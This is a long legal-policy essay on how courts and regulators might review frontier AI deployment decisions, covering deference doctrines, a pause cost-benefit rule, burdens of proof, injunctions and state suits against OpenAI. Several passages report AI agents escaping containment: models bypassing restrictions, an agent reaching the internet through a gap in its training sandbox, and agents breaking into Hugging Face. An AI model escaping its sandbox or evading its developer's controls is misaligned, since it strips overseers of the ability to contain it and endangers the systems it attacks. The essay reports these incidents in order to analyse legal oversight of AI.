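In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), fishing companies objected to a rule that made them pay for the observers who monitored their herring catch. The statute did not clearly say whether the government could require this. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that for forty years judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court ended that requirement, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still learn from an agency's experience. The Court kept the deferential tests for reviewing an agency's factual findings and policy choices.

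A judge decides whether "release" in the export rules covers answering questions over the internet, but should usually accept an agency's reasonable finding that a model produced a working cyber weapon in a test. It is less clear who decides whether a 30% success rate in a simulation is a "material risk", the phrase in the FRONTIER Act, because the answer depends on both the facts and the meaning of the phrase. In the 1940s, the U.S. Supreme Court deferred to an agency on a similar mixed question, whether newspaper sellers were "employees", but it has since said that it was far from consistent about this. Congress could avoid the dispute by writing "a risk that the Secretary considers material". Judges would then check only that the Secretary had stayed within the limits of that power and reasoned sensibly.

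### Bazelon and Leventhal

Two judges set out the main disagreement about technical review in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The Clean Air Act let the EPA restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health". In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages over five years. No study could neatly isolate the harm from car exhaust, because people also absorb lead from food and old paint. The agency instead combined calculations, population surveys and experiments. In one experiment, volunteer prisoners breathed air high in lead for 18 weeks, and their average blood lead level almost doubled.

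A panel of three judges reviewed the science, found clear errors of judgement and set the rules aside. The full court then upheld them by five votes to four. The majority held that it needed only to find a "rational basis in the evidence" for the rules, whether or not it agreed with the agency.

Chief Judge David Bazelon and Judge Harold Leventhal voted with the majority, and both thought the panel had gone too far. Bazelon explained that "technically illiterate judges" are dangerously unreliable when they weigh scientific evidence. He wanted courts to insist on good procedure instead, by requiring the agency to organise its evidence, show when each study arrived and give people a chance to comment, so that scientists and the public could find mistakes.

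Leventhal replied that this amounted to abdication. In his view, Congress can safely give agencies broad powers only because courts check that agencies use those powers rationally, and a judge who doesn't understand the subject can't do that. He wanted judges to learn enough background to follow the argument, then show restraint by leaving close calls to the agency.

METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol support Bazelon's fear, since a judge trying to be even-handed might well have picked the middle one, which was probably the worst. But a developer can follow every procedure and still draw a conclusion that its tests don't support, such as that ten runs without an escape attempt prove the model is safe. A judge who checks only the procedure would miss this error, even though it takes very little statistics to see that ten runs are too few.

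Two years after Ethyl, the Supreme Court's Vermont Yankee decision stopped judges from adding to the procedures that statutes require, which ruled out much of Bazelon's approach in federal court. State Farm is closer to Leventhal. The Court has told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, an approach that Elliott (2021) calls "no look" review. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted to something similar during deliberations over the case that Loper Bright later overruled. Caputo quotes him as saying, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." If the developer made the original decision, a confused reviewer who did the same would be siding with the company under review.

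A board for frontier AI could use both judges' ideas. A legislature can write Bazelon's procedures into the statute, including disclosure of every test run. Leventhal described a practical way to limit what a judge has to learn. Once a challenger supports an objection with facts, the reviewer looks for an answer in the record and sends the decision back if there isn't one. The reviewer then needs to understand the disputed point rather than the whole field.

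### What a "significant risk" requires

The Ethyl majority treated danger as a combination of probability and severity, so a small chance of very serious harm could count as a danger. The Supreme Court was more demanding in the Benzene case (1980).

Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the workplace limit from 10 parts per million to one. It reasoned that nobody had established a safe level for a carcinogen, so the limit should be as low as industry could achieve. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980), the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million was "sketchy at best", and the Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Marraro and Marfin (2020) explain that a plurality of the justices (the largest group on the winning side, but not a majority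 of the Court) held that OSHA first had to find a significant risk to workers' health.

OSHA had to show that the risk at the existing level was more likely than not significant. The plurality said that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. As Elliott notes, the agency did not need anything "approaching scientific certainty". It could use the best available evidence and make cautious assumptions.

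The four dissenters objected that workers would bear the risk while science couldn't yet answer the questions. *Safety Law—Occupational Safety and Health—The Benzene Case* quotes Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, as saying at oral argument, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result." In 1987, OSHA again adopted the limit of one part per million, this time with a numerical estimate of the risk. The requirement had improved the agency's reasoning but left the old limit in force for years.

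The test can also prevent new limits altogether. A U.S. Department of Justice brief describes how OSHA later considered the dust in cottonseed oil mills. All the medical experts agreed that the dust had some biological effect and recommended health checks for workers. But the Secretary of Labor found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower limits could substantially reduce.

Under a similar law, an AI regulator could not halt a model merely because nobody knows a safe level of hacking ability. It would need to explain how the danger arises, for example with test results, an estimate of how many criminals could use the model, and evidence of how often real defences fail. It could use cautious assumptions if it stated them. Such an explanation is feasible for cyberattacks, but harder for a model escaping its developer's control. OSHA could extrapolate from workers who had breathed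 a lot of benzene, but there is no comparable history of AI catastrophes.

### The European test

EU courts ask whether an institution made a "manifest error" in a complex scientific assessment. In Pfizer Animal Health v Council (2002), Pfizer challenged the Council of the EU's ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The Council feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect humans. It imposed the ban even though the EU's own scientific committee had advised that the drug posed no immediate risk.

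The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It held that the institutions could take precautions before anyone had fully proved the danger, but not against a purely hypothetical risk. They first needed as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed. The Council could reject its committee's conclusion if it gave reasons of comparable scientific quality, and the court found that it had, partly by using evidence from the committee's report.

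A regulator with little data has an easier task under Pfizer than under Benzene, because Pfizer doesn't require it to show that a significant risk is more likely than not. The Commission could probably restrict a frontier model based on a few worrying tests and a credible explanation of how harm would follow, even if some independent experts disagreed. But judges must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support the conclusion, as the Court of Justice held in Commission v Tetra Laval, a 2005 merger case.

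### When a short pause is worth its cost

These tests leave open how large a risk should justify a temporary pause. One simple rule is to pause if

p × L × r > D,

where p is the chance that the harm happens during the pause if the model stays available, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of the risk that the pause removes, and D is the cost of the delay. Dividing both sides by L × r gives the lowest probability that justifies a pause:

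p > D ÷ (L × r).

If the loss would be $1 billion, the pause removes half the risk and the delay costs $20 million, then p must exceed $20 million ÷ $500 million, or 4%.

| Change | L | r | D | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | 0.5 | $20 million | 4% |
| Ten times the loss | $10 billion | 0.5 | $20 million | 0.4% |
| Pause removes little of the risk | $1 billion | 0.1 | $20 million | 20% |
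| Costlier delay | $1 billion | 0.5 | $100 million | 20% |
| Delay costs more than it could save | $1 billion | 0.5 | $600 million | 120%, so never |

The probability has to cover the same period as the pause. An annual risk of 4% is only about 0.5% over 45 days, which is too low to justify a pause on the original figures. The annual risk would have to be about 28%. It is also easy to set r too high, because if nobody tests or repairs the model during the pause, the same accident may happen a month later. If testers use the time well, the pause may also reduce later risks, a benefit this version of the rule leaves out.

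The calculation is useful because the reviewer only has to decide whether p is above or below a threshold, but even that may be impossible for a catastrophe that has never happened. Suppose one credible expert puts p at 0.1% and another at 10%. Their ordinary average is about 5%, which justifies a pause at the 4% threshold. Their geometric mean is 1%, ten times the lower estimate and a tenth of the higher, which doesn't justify a pause. The decision would then depend on which average the reviewer chose.

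Irreversible harm creates a different problem, because if a challenger values the loss at $1 quadrillion, the threshold falls to one in 25 million and almost any frightening story justifies a pause. But a reviewer who left out such losses would be ignoring the main reason for reviewing frontier models. The best answer is probably to require some evidence that the danger is real, as the court did in Pfizer, and then do the calculation with extra weight on harm that nobody can undo. Delay can also cause permanent harm, for instance if hospitals don't get a tool that would have found the flaws in their systems before criminals did.

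The estimates usually come from people with an interest in the result. A developer that puts the cost of delay at $200 million instead of $20 million raises the threshold from 4% to 40%. Its sales forecasts from before the dispute would be more trustworthy than a figure its lawyers produced for the hearing. The reviewer should also count costs to the public as a whole. If customers switch to a competitor for a month, much of what the developer loses is the competitor's gain. Challengers have the opposite incentive and may present the worst imaginable loss as the expected one.

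### Who should have to prove it?

If the evidence can't show whether p is above or below 4%, the side with the burden of proof loses, whether that is a developer that has to show the risk is below 4% or a government that has to show it is above.

The best argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it has the model, the test results and the engineers, so it can produce better evidence at lower cost than anyone else. It will also look harder for problems if missing evidence counts against it. Drug companies have had to prove safety before selling a new medicine in the United States since 1938, and safety cases likewise require the developer to show that its system is safe. But no one can prove that a very rare disaster won't happen, so a strict standard of proof would amount to a ban. The burden makes sense only with an achievable standard, such as showing that the model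 passed specified tests and that its safeguards survived serious attempts to break them.

Putting the burden on the government protects people and companies from official power. A government that only has to express concern can use safety as a pretext, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which Judge Lin found to be unlawful retaliation, shows that this risk is realistic. Unlike ordinary challengers, the government can also demand documents and hire testers. This burden seems most appropriate when officials want to withdraw a model that many people already depend on. If an order restricts speech, the Constitution may require the government to prove even more. However, placing the burden on the government may discourage developers from running tests whose results could help it.

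In most lawsuits the challenger has the burden of proof, because anyone who wants a court to interfere should have to show why. This discourages weak claims and lets people rely on decisions already made. The rule is a good one when an independent body has examined and approved the model and the challenger has had access to the evidence. Without that access, the challenger may lose simply because the developer has all the relevant documents.

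A burden that shifts during the case can deal with that problem. The challenger begins with a credible showing, such as an outside evaluator's finding that a model took over a simulated network in three of ten runs, and the developer must then answer it. The D.C. Circuit used a version of this approach in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). Carmakers wanted another year to meet new emission limits and had to prove that the necessary technology wasn't available. They submitted test results, and the EPA responded with a prediction that they could comply. Leventhal, writing for the court, held that the EPA then had to show that its prediction was reliable. He also thought that wrongly refusing the extra year could do more damage than wrongly allowing it. *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline*, a 1975 comment, describes a shift in the regulator's favour.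 Once the government had proved that vinyl chloride endangered workers, a court in effect left the industry to prove that it couldn't meet the new limit.

A law that shifts the burden of proof to the developer should specify whether it shifts only the duty to produce evidence or also the burden of persuasion. In American employment discrimination cases, an employer that faces a credible claim has to produce a lawful reason for what it did, but the employee still has to persuade the court. For frontier AI, a duty to produce evidence may often be enough, because the main thing the challenger lacks is the test data. If the developer refuses to provide the data, the reviewer can assume that they are unfavourable. Shifting the burden of persuasion as well is a stronger step, and it makes more sense before a new model's release than after a year of safe use.

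The initial showing could resemble a contention in a nuclear case, which is a specific claim with some support. But someone outside the company must be able to make it, or the burden will never shift. A developer could prevent such a showing by refusing to let anyone test the model.

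## Ordering a pause, conditions or a new decision

A challenger who proves that a deployment decision was unlawful still needs a useful court order. Judges' options range from making the decision-maker publish reasons to stopping a model's training. Florida asked a state court for the most drastic kind of order in September 2026, in its suit against OpenAI.

### Seven orders, from mild to severe

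| Order | What the challenger should have to prove | How to check compliance | Can a court undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish reasons | The decision-maker had a duty to explain and didn't | Read them | No, once the reasons are out |
| Reconsider the decision | An error or gap that could have changed the result | Compare the new reasons with the ruling | Yes |
| Run further tests | A specific doubt that a named test could settle | A neutral tester repeats some of the runs | Yes, apart from the cost and delay |
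| Limit users or functions | The danger comes from those users or functions | Test accounts and access logs | Yes, within hours if the developer hosts the model |
| Appoint a monitor | Past breaches, or secrecy that would hide new ones | The monitor reports to the court | Yes, but the monitor has already seen the secrets |
| Suspend deployment | Serious harm that narrower limits would not prevent | Outsiders try to use the model; inspectors check internal logs | Partly, since customers may have left |
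| Stop training | Training itself is dangerous, or nobody could contain the finished model | Inspectors read computing records and question staff | Partly; training can resume from a saved copy, but the lost time is gone |

A court that finds a government decision badly explained usually cancels it and sends it back to the agency, but it can leave the decision in force while the agency tries again. In Allied-Signal v. NRC (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the choice depends on how serious the fault is and how much disruption cancelling would cause. Suppose an agency approved a model that hospitals now rely on, but explained one minor test poorly. A judge could sensibly leave the approval in force for a few weeks. Doing so would be unwise if the agency had failed to explain whether the model could escape its developer's control.

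American judges are supposed to choose the mildest order that works. In Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms (2010), the Department of Agriculture had lifted its restrictions on alfalfa engineered to survive weedkiller without first doing a full environmental study. Farmers feared that its pollen would contaminate their ordinary alfalfa. The trial judge cancelled the decision, banned almost all further planting and barred the department from allowing even limited planting until it had done the study. The Supreme Court threw out both bans. It held that cancelling the decision was enough, because the department might still find a way to allow some planting without harming anyone.

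A monitor is most useful when outsiders can't see whether a company is obeying. The 2002 judgment in the government's antitrust case against Microsoft created a committee of three technical experts, who had access to the company's source code and were paid by Microsoft. The committee lasted until 2011. A monitor at an AI developer could similarly watch how the company uses a model internally.

An order to stop training is the hardest to check from a distance. Electricity use shows roughly how much computing a data centre is doing, but not what the computing is for. Training that rewards a model for completing tasks also consists largely of running the model, as customers do, so inspectors would have to see the records of individual computing jobs to tell the two apart.

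A court could go further and order a developer to delete a model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required this of Everalbum, a photo app that had trained facial recognition software on its customers' pictures. Deletion is permanent and destroys evidence, so it is a poor choice for an interim order.

### Once the weights are public

If a developer has published a model's weights, a court can order the developer and any hosting site that is a party to the case to take them down, but it can't find every copy. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating.

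Once a model's weights are public, limits on users or functions fail almost completely, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and train it to stop refusing requests. Suspending the model stops only the developer's own service. Further tests are still worth ordering because hospitals and software companies can learn from them what to defend against, and an order can still prevent the developer from publishing a stronger version.

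A New York judge, Lewis Kaplan, faced a similar problem in 2000. Film studios wanted him to stop a hacker magazine from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, although copies were already all over the internet. He worried that an order might be pointless but granted it anyway, reasoning that defendants could otherwise defeat any order by getting enough other people to copy the material first. A developer that expects to lose a hearing could do the same by uploading its model once. The reviewer therefore needs the power to forbid publication until the hearing is over, because a ban is easy to lift if the developer wins.

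### Florida's suit

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. His office's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, and makes ten claims. Four, under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, allege unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices, and the collection of data from children under 13 without the parental consent that federal privacy law requires. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

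The state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe even though the chatbot had given advice on murder, encouraged suicide and made children dependent on it. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* reports that the suit followed prosecutors' review of chat logs from the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes OpenAI's earlier reply that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime" and that hundreds of millions of people use it for legitimate purposes.

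The case then spent ten weeks in federal court. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI moved it there on 2 July, arguing that the claim about children's data depended on federal law. Florida called the move "preposterous". Judge Aileen Cannon sent the case back to the state court in Highlands County, holding that a state claim based on a breach of federal law did not give her jurisdiction. Mealey's reported the ruling on 10 September in *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

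On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction lasting until the trial. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) lists the six things OpenAI would have to stop doing. The right-hand column of the table gives the likely point of dispute for each.

| OpenAI would have to stop | What the two sides would probably argue about |
|---|---|
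| Developing new models without independent safeguards and approval | Who approves, by what standard, and whether a Florida order can cover training elsewhere |
| Offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida | How to check ages without collecting more data about everyone |
| Collecting data from under-13s without verified parental consent and strong age checks | Whether OpenAI actually knows that particular users are children |
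| Marketing ChatGPT as safe, reliable or accurate, and omitting a warning at each login | Whether the marketing misleads people, and whether the warning would be accurate |
| Letting ChatGPT present itself as having feelings, consciousness or thought, including by using the first person | Whether the word "I" deceives anyone |
| Prolonging conversations to keep users engaged | How to tell a ploy from a useful follow-up question |

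Florida did not specifically ask for the ban on developing new models in its original complaint. An interim order is meant to protect whatever the final judgment might grant, so OpenAI could object that Florida is asking for more before the trial than it requested in the final judgment. Florida could answer that it listed inadequate safety testing in the complaint as one of OpenAI's unfair practices and asked the court to stop all of them. It could also amend the complaint.

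### OpenAI's words as evidence

Uthmeier took much of his evidence from OpenAI. He cited its disclosure on 16 September of six incidents in which models had bypassed their restrictions. The number had grown to several dozen by 25 September. He also quoted Altman, who had told the United Nations Security Council that companies should not train models without "an extremely strong case" that they could keep them under human control. Paul Christiano, a board member, had written that he did not think OpenAI was "currently on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level". Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had called for "extreme caution".

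According to Engadget, Uthmeier called this a rare case in which the defendants had publicly endorsed the injunction, and wrote that they had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". That claim overstates what they had said, because Altman could want rules for all companies without wanting a Florida judge to stop only his company.

The statements are strong evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger, and Christiano's comes close to an admission that its precautions were inadequate. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI misled consumers, which Florida has to prove, because it is hard to argue that executives who warned the United Nations about their own product were hiding the problem. The state's better argument is that parents choosing a homework tool see the company's advertisements, not its executives' speeches.

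In response, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had already paused training of its most capable models and would work with Florida and other states on rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Hindustan Times reported in mid-November that, according to court records, the motion was still pending.

### The test for an interim order

Federal judges use a four-part test from Winter v. NRDC (2008) to decide whether to grant a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. The challenger must be likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, and the balance of hardship and the public interest must both favour the order. In Winter, environmental groups wanted limits on Navy sonar exercises off California because they believed the sonar injured whales. A lower court had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable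 harm, which the Supreme Court found too lenient. The Court added that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm to the whales even if that harm was likely.

If applicants must show that harm is likely, those who fear a catastrophe may be unable to get a pause. A 4% chance of disaster in the period a short pause would cover might justify the pause once the severity of the disaster is taken into account, but few judges would call 4% "likely".

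Florida courts usually apply a similar test, but Uthmeier argues that when the state enforces a law that expressly allows injunctions, it only has to show a substantial likelihood of success, not irreparable harm. Florida appeals courts have accepted versions of this argument when local governments enforced their ordinances, on the theory that lawmakers have already decided that breaking the law harms the public. By contrast, in Starbucks v. McKinney (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court told federal judges to apply the full test even when the federal labour board asks for an injunction.

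The shortcut is reasonable for misleading advertisements and children's data, because Florida's legislature has prohibited deceptive and unfair trade practices. It is much less convincing for training, since the legislature has never decided that developing a model without outside approval is harmful.

Some of the claims are also more likely to succeed than others. In three suits by victims of the university shooting, OpenAI has argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If ChatGPT were not a product, the defective-design claim would fail, but the consumer protection claims would survive because that law also covers services. In late November, OpenAI was still asking a judge to dismiss the victims' amended claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says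 Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). In 2025, another federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to go ahead if they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed.

The hardships are most evenly balanced for the training ban. OpenAI's expensive chips would sit idle while competitors caught up. Private challengers normally have to put up money to cover such losses in case the order turns out to be wrong, but a Florida judge can waive this for the state, so OpenAI might never recover anything. On the public interest, OpenAI can argue, as the judge in Hunt's Hawaii case accepted, that stopping one developer leaves the others free to continue. Florida can answer that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's, and that the public benefits from stopping even one source of break-ins.

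### Does a voluntary pause make an order unnecessary?

On 25 September, three days before Florida's motion, OpenAI reported that it had paused "all training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" of its most capable models. Inference means running a model after training. An agent in a closed training environment had reached a public chatbot through a gap in the environment's system for looking up internet addresses. This was the company's second pause in less than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*.

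A voluntary pause doesn't normally end a lawsuit, but it can still persuade a judge not to issue an order. In United States v. W. T. Grant (1953), the government sued a man for sitting on the boards of competing companies, and he then resigned. The Supreme Court held that his resignation did not end the case, but that the trial judge could refuse an injunction because the government had not shown a real danger that he would do it again. The judge could consider how sincere and effective the change was, and how serious the earlier conduct had been.

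These considerations mostly help Florida. OpenAI had stopped once before and started again, and it said it would resume when it was "confident" in its additional safeguards, which left the decision to OpenAI. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the pause had evidently ended at least in part before any judge ruled on the motion. The pause also weakens the hardship argument, because an order to continue a pause burdens a company less than an order to begin one. OpenAI could fairly reply that it gives up a lot if it needs a judge's permission to restart, and that companies will hesitate to pause if pausing invites an injunction.

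The best answer may be a modest order that makes the company's promise enforceable. The judge could require OpenAI to give Florida ten days' notice before resuming training, with a description of the new safeguards. The state could then ask for more if the safeguards looked inadequate, and OpenAI would lose little time if they were good.

### Approval by whom, and of what?

An injunction must make clear what it forbids. In 1967 the Supreme Court reversed a trial judge's decision to hold a dockworkers' union in contempt after a work stoppage, because the judge's order had never stated what the union had to do. The order required the union to comply with an arbitrator's award, but the award had only interpreted part of a contract. Florida's court rules similarly require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail.

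The ban on developing models without "independent third-party guardrails and approval", in WLRN's wording, would probably fail this test unless the judge added to it. The ban has no named approver or standard. OpenAI could hire a friendly consultant and claim to have complied, while Florida could reject even METR because METR has worked with OpenAI before. "Developing" a model clearly includes training GPT-7 from scratch, but it is unclear whether it also includes the adjustments engineers regularly make to existing models, sometimes to make them safer.

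A judge could write a more definite order. For example, it could bar OpenAI from starting any training run above a stated amount of computing until one of three named evaluators had certified in writing that the training environment had no route to the internet and that monitoring could shut down an agent within a stated time. Safety repairs would be exempt. If the evaluator refused to certify, OpenAI could ask the judge to decide within a week, so that a private organisation would not have the final say. Someone with technical knowledge would have to help draft such an order, and the evaluators would have to agree to the job.

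### Eight more states

A coalition of states complained to OpenAI in a letter dated 4 August, before most of them sued. They accused the company of running an agent without its usual cyber filters and failing to confirm that its "isolated" test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The states demanded that OpenAI stop all tests that had led to the hacking until it showed it could run them in a controlled way (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Such a letter has no legal force, but Alabama followed it with a subpoena for documents.

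On 14 October, eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, as Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) explain in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*. The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia allege that OpenAI violated consumer protection law and created a public nuisance. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* quotes Kris Kobach of Kansas on waiting for federal legislation: "We are not going to hold our breath." OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT. It also said its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the Hugging Face incident, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*.

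Besides penalties and changes to ChatGPT, the states want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). thezvi describes the demand more broadly. An order in those words would be even harder to enforce than Florida's. A model could be said to improve itself by writing code for its successor, or merely by sorting training data. People disagree about human values, and no existing test can ensure that a model shares them. The August demand was better drafted, because OpenAI at least knew which tests the states meant.

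Eight judges could also give eight different definitions, and a Florida judge could add a ninth. OpenAI would probably follow the strictest one or negotiate. In August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that included stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. The same month, New Mexico won a $567 million order against Meta to repair a public nuisance, on top of a $375 million penalty for 75,000 violations at $5,000 each. Florida's maximum for a wilful violation is $10,000, so the same number of violations there could cost up to $750 million. With that much at stake, a company may accept detailed conditions that a judge would hesitate to impose.

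### How far one court's order can reach

The provision of Florida's consumer law that Uthmeier relies on makes an injunction "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware doubts that the order would have force outside Florida. Although a court can sometimes order a company under its jurisdiction to act outside the state, a state's law normally governs business within that state, and OpenAI could argue that it trains its models elsewhere. Altman has also reserved the right to argue that Florida courts have no jurisdiction over him personally.

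The state could avoid some of this by regulating sales. In National Pork Producers v. Ross (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. Florida might similarly forbid OpenAI from offering Floridians any model it trained without outside approval. That would put real pressure on the company, but it would not stop an agent being trained in a distant data centre from breaking into a Florida hospital's computers.

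Federal courts face a different limit, on whom their orders can protect. In Trump v. CASA (2025), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that federal judges probably have no power to issue universal injunctions, which block a policy for everyone, including people who have not sued. Three judges had issued such injunctions against President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship. Judges may order only what is needed to give the challengers complete relief. The Court did not rule out class actions, and it left open whether judges can still cancel an agency's rule for everybody under the Administrative Procedure Act.

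Sometimes complete relief for one person unavoidably helps others. The Court gave the example of a neighbour who plays loud music all night. A judge can only help the person who sues by ordering her to turn it down, which helps the whole street. The same is true of a model that may escape its developer's control, because the developer can't contain it for one challenger alone. Access to a model is easier to grant to a single challenger. If Legion had won its case over Fable 5, a judge could have let Anthropic serve Legion's Canadian staff and left the ban in place for every other foreign customer.

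CASA interprets the powers that Congress gave federal courts in 1789, so it doesn't bind the state judges hearing the Florida case, the eight states' cases or the nonprofits' request for a freeze.

### When stopping a model restricts speech

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, orders that forbid speech before it happens. In a rare exception in 1979, a federal judge blocked *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge reasoned that wrongly ruling for the magazine might contribute to nuclear war, whereas wrongly ruling for the government would restrict free speech. Six months later a newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case.

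Courts have not settled whether a frontier model is speech, and the answer may differ for its code, its weights and its replies. In Bernstein v. Department of Justice (1999), a mathematician wanted to publish an encryption program, but the Commerce Department treated publication as an export that needed a licence. A panel of the Ninth Circuit held that source code can be speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas, though it stressed that not all software is expressive. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and no final ruling followed. Developers would find it harder to argue that weights are speech, because weights are billions of numbers that no one can read as an argument, although researchers do learn from studying them.

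In the DVD case, the federal appeals court in New York accepted in 2001 that the program was speech but upheld the order against it because the order targeted what the program did, not any message. That reasoning would help a government that restricted a model because it can break into networks. It would help much less with Florida's ban on first-person language, which directly controls the words ChatGPT may use. If ChatGPT's replies are speech, that ban is probably the most vulnerable part of the motion.

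In the Character.AI case, the judge was not ready to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, at least at that early stage. The same dispute has come up in the litigation over the Florida State shooting, where a victim's widow argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A strong counterargument is that users have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it.

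Lawmakers can help a licensing system survive a court challenge by including protections from older cases. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a Baltimore cinema owner showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court struck down the scheme because the owner of a banned film had to start a court case himself and could wait months for an answer. The Court required censors to decide within a short fixed time, go to court promptly to defend a ban and carry the burden of proof there. Other cases require clear criteria, so that officials can't refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant. Including all these protections would be prudent, though they may not all be necessary if a licence depends on hacking ability and not on content, because the Court relaxed them in 2002 for permits to hold events in Chicago's parks.

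Anthropic's draft bill would probably meet these requirements, because a judge decides first. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional orders are more vulnerable. If a court decided that releasing a model is speech, Congress could fix much of this weakness by requiring the Secretary of Commerce to go to a judge within a few days of halting a model and prove the danger.

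## Forming principles through cases or rules

Florida and the eight other states could end up with nine rulings on what OpenAI must do before it develops a new model. Each would bind only the parties, but other developers would study it to learn what they can safely do, and lawyers would cite it in the next case. Principles can develop this way, one dispute at a time. Alternatively, a legislature or agency can write a general rule in advance.

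### How a ruling becomes a principle

A court tells the parties what to do in its order and gives reasons that help others predict future orders. Arthur Goodhart, a legal scholar then at Cambridge, argued in 1930 that lawyers can find the principle of a case by identifying the material facts, meaning those the judge treated as important, and the conclusion the judge drew from them. If a court holds a developer liable for ignoring its testers' warning, the warning is a material fact, but the developer's address is not.

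A later court can extend the ruling by analogy to a case with similar material facts. It can also distinguish the ruling by pointing to a difference that matters to the reason behind it. If that reason no longer makes sense, a court with enough authority can overrule it.

American product liability law developed case by case. In 1852 New York's highest court let a woman sue a manufacturer that had labelled a jar of poisonous belladonna as dandelion extract, even though it had not sold her the jar directly. Over the following decades, judges decided which other products were dangerous in the way poison is, including a badly built scaffold but not a flywheel on a circular saw. In MacPherson v. Buick (1916), about a car wheel that collapsed, Judge Benjamin Cardozo replaced this comparison with the principle that a manufacturer must take care with any product likely to endanger people if it is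 badly made. The principle took 64 years to emerge, which is far too long for a technology like frontier AI that changes every few months.

Rulings also differ in authority. The Washington appeals court's decision upholding the Pentagon's second designation of Anthropic governs similar cases there unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it. Other judges may follow a trial judge's decision, such as Judge Bernal's refusal to block California's training-data law, but they don't have to. Legion's suit over Fable 5 ended without a ruling, so it set no precedent.

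In each of three hypothetical rulings by a review board, a developer wants to release a model that took over a simulated company network in three of ten runs, and has built filters to block requests for such attacks. Rulings B and C each differ from ruling A in one fact.

| Hypothetical ruling | Facts | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The model stays on the developer's servers, and an independent evaluator has tested the filters | The developer may release it | Someone without a stake in the launch has tried to break the filters, and the developer can repair them |
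| B | As in A, but only the developer's own staff have tested the filters | The developer must wait for an outside test | Staff may miss weaknesses in their own work |
| C | As in A, but the developer will publish the weights | The developer may not release it | Users can remove the filters, so the test says little about what people could do |

Together, the rulings establish the principle that a developer may release a model with this much hacking ability if an independent evaluator has tested its safeguards and the developer can keep them in place. Ruling A alone might have meant that any hosted model is acceptable, and only Ruling B shows that the independent testing mattered.

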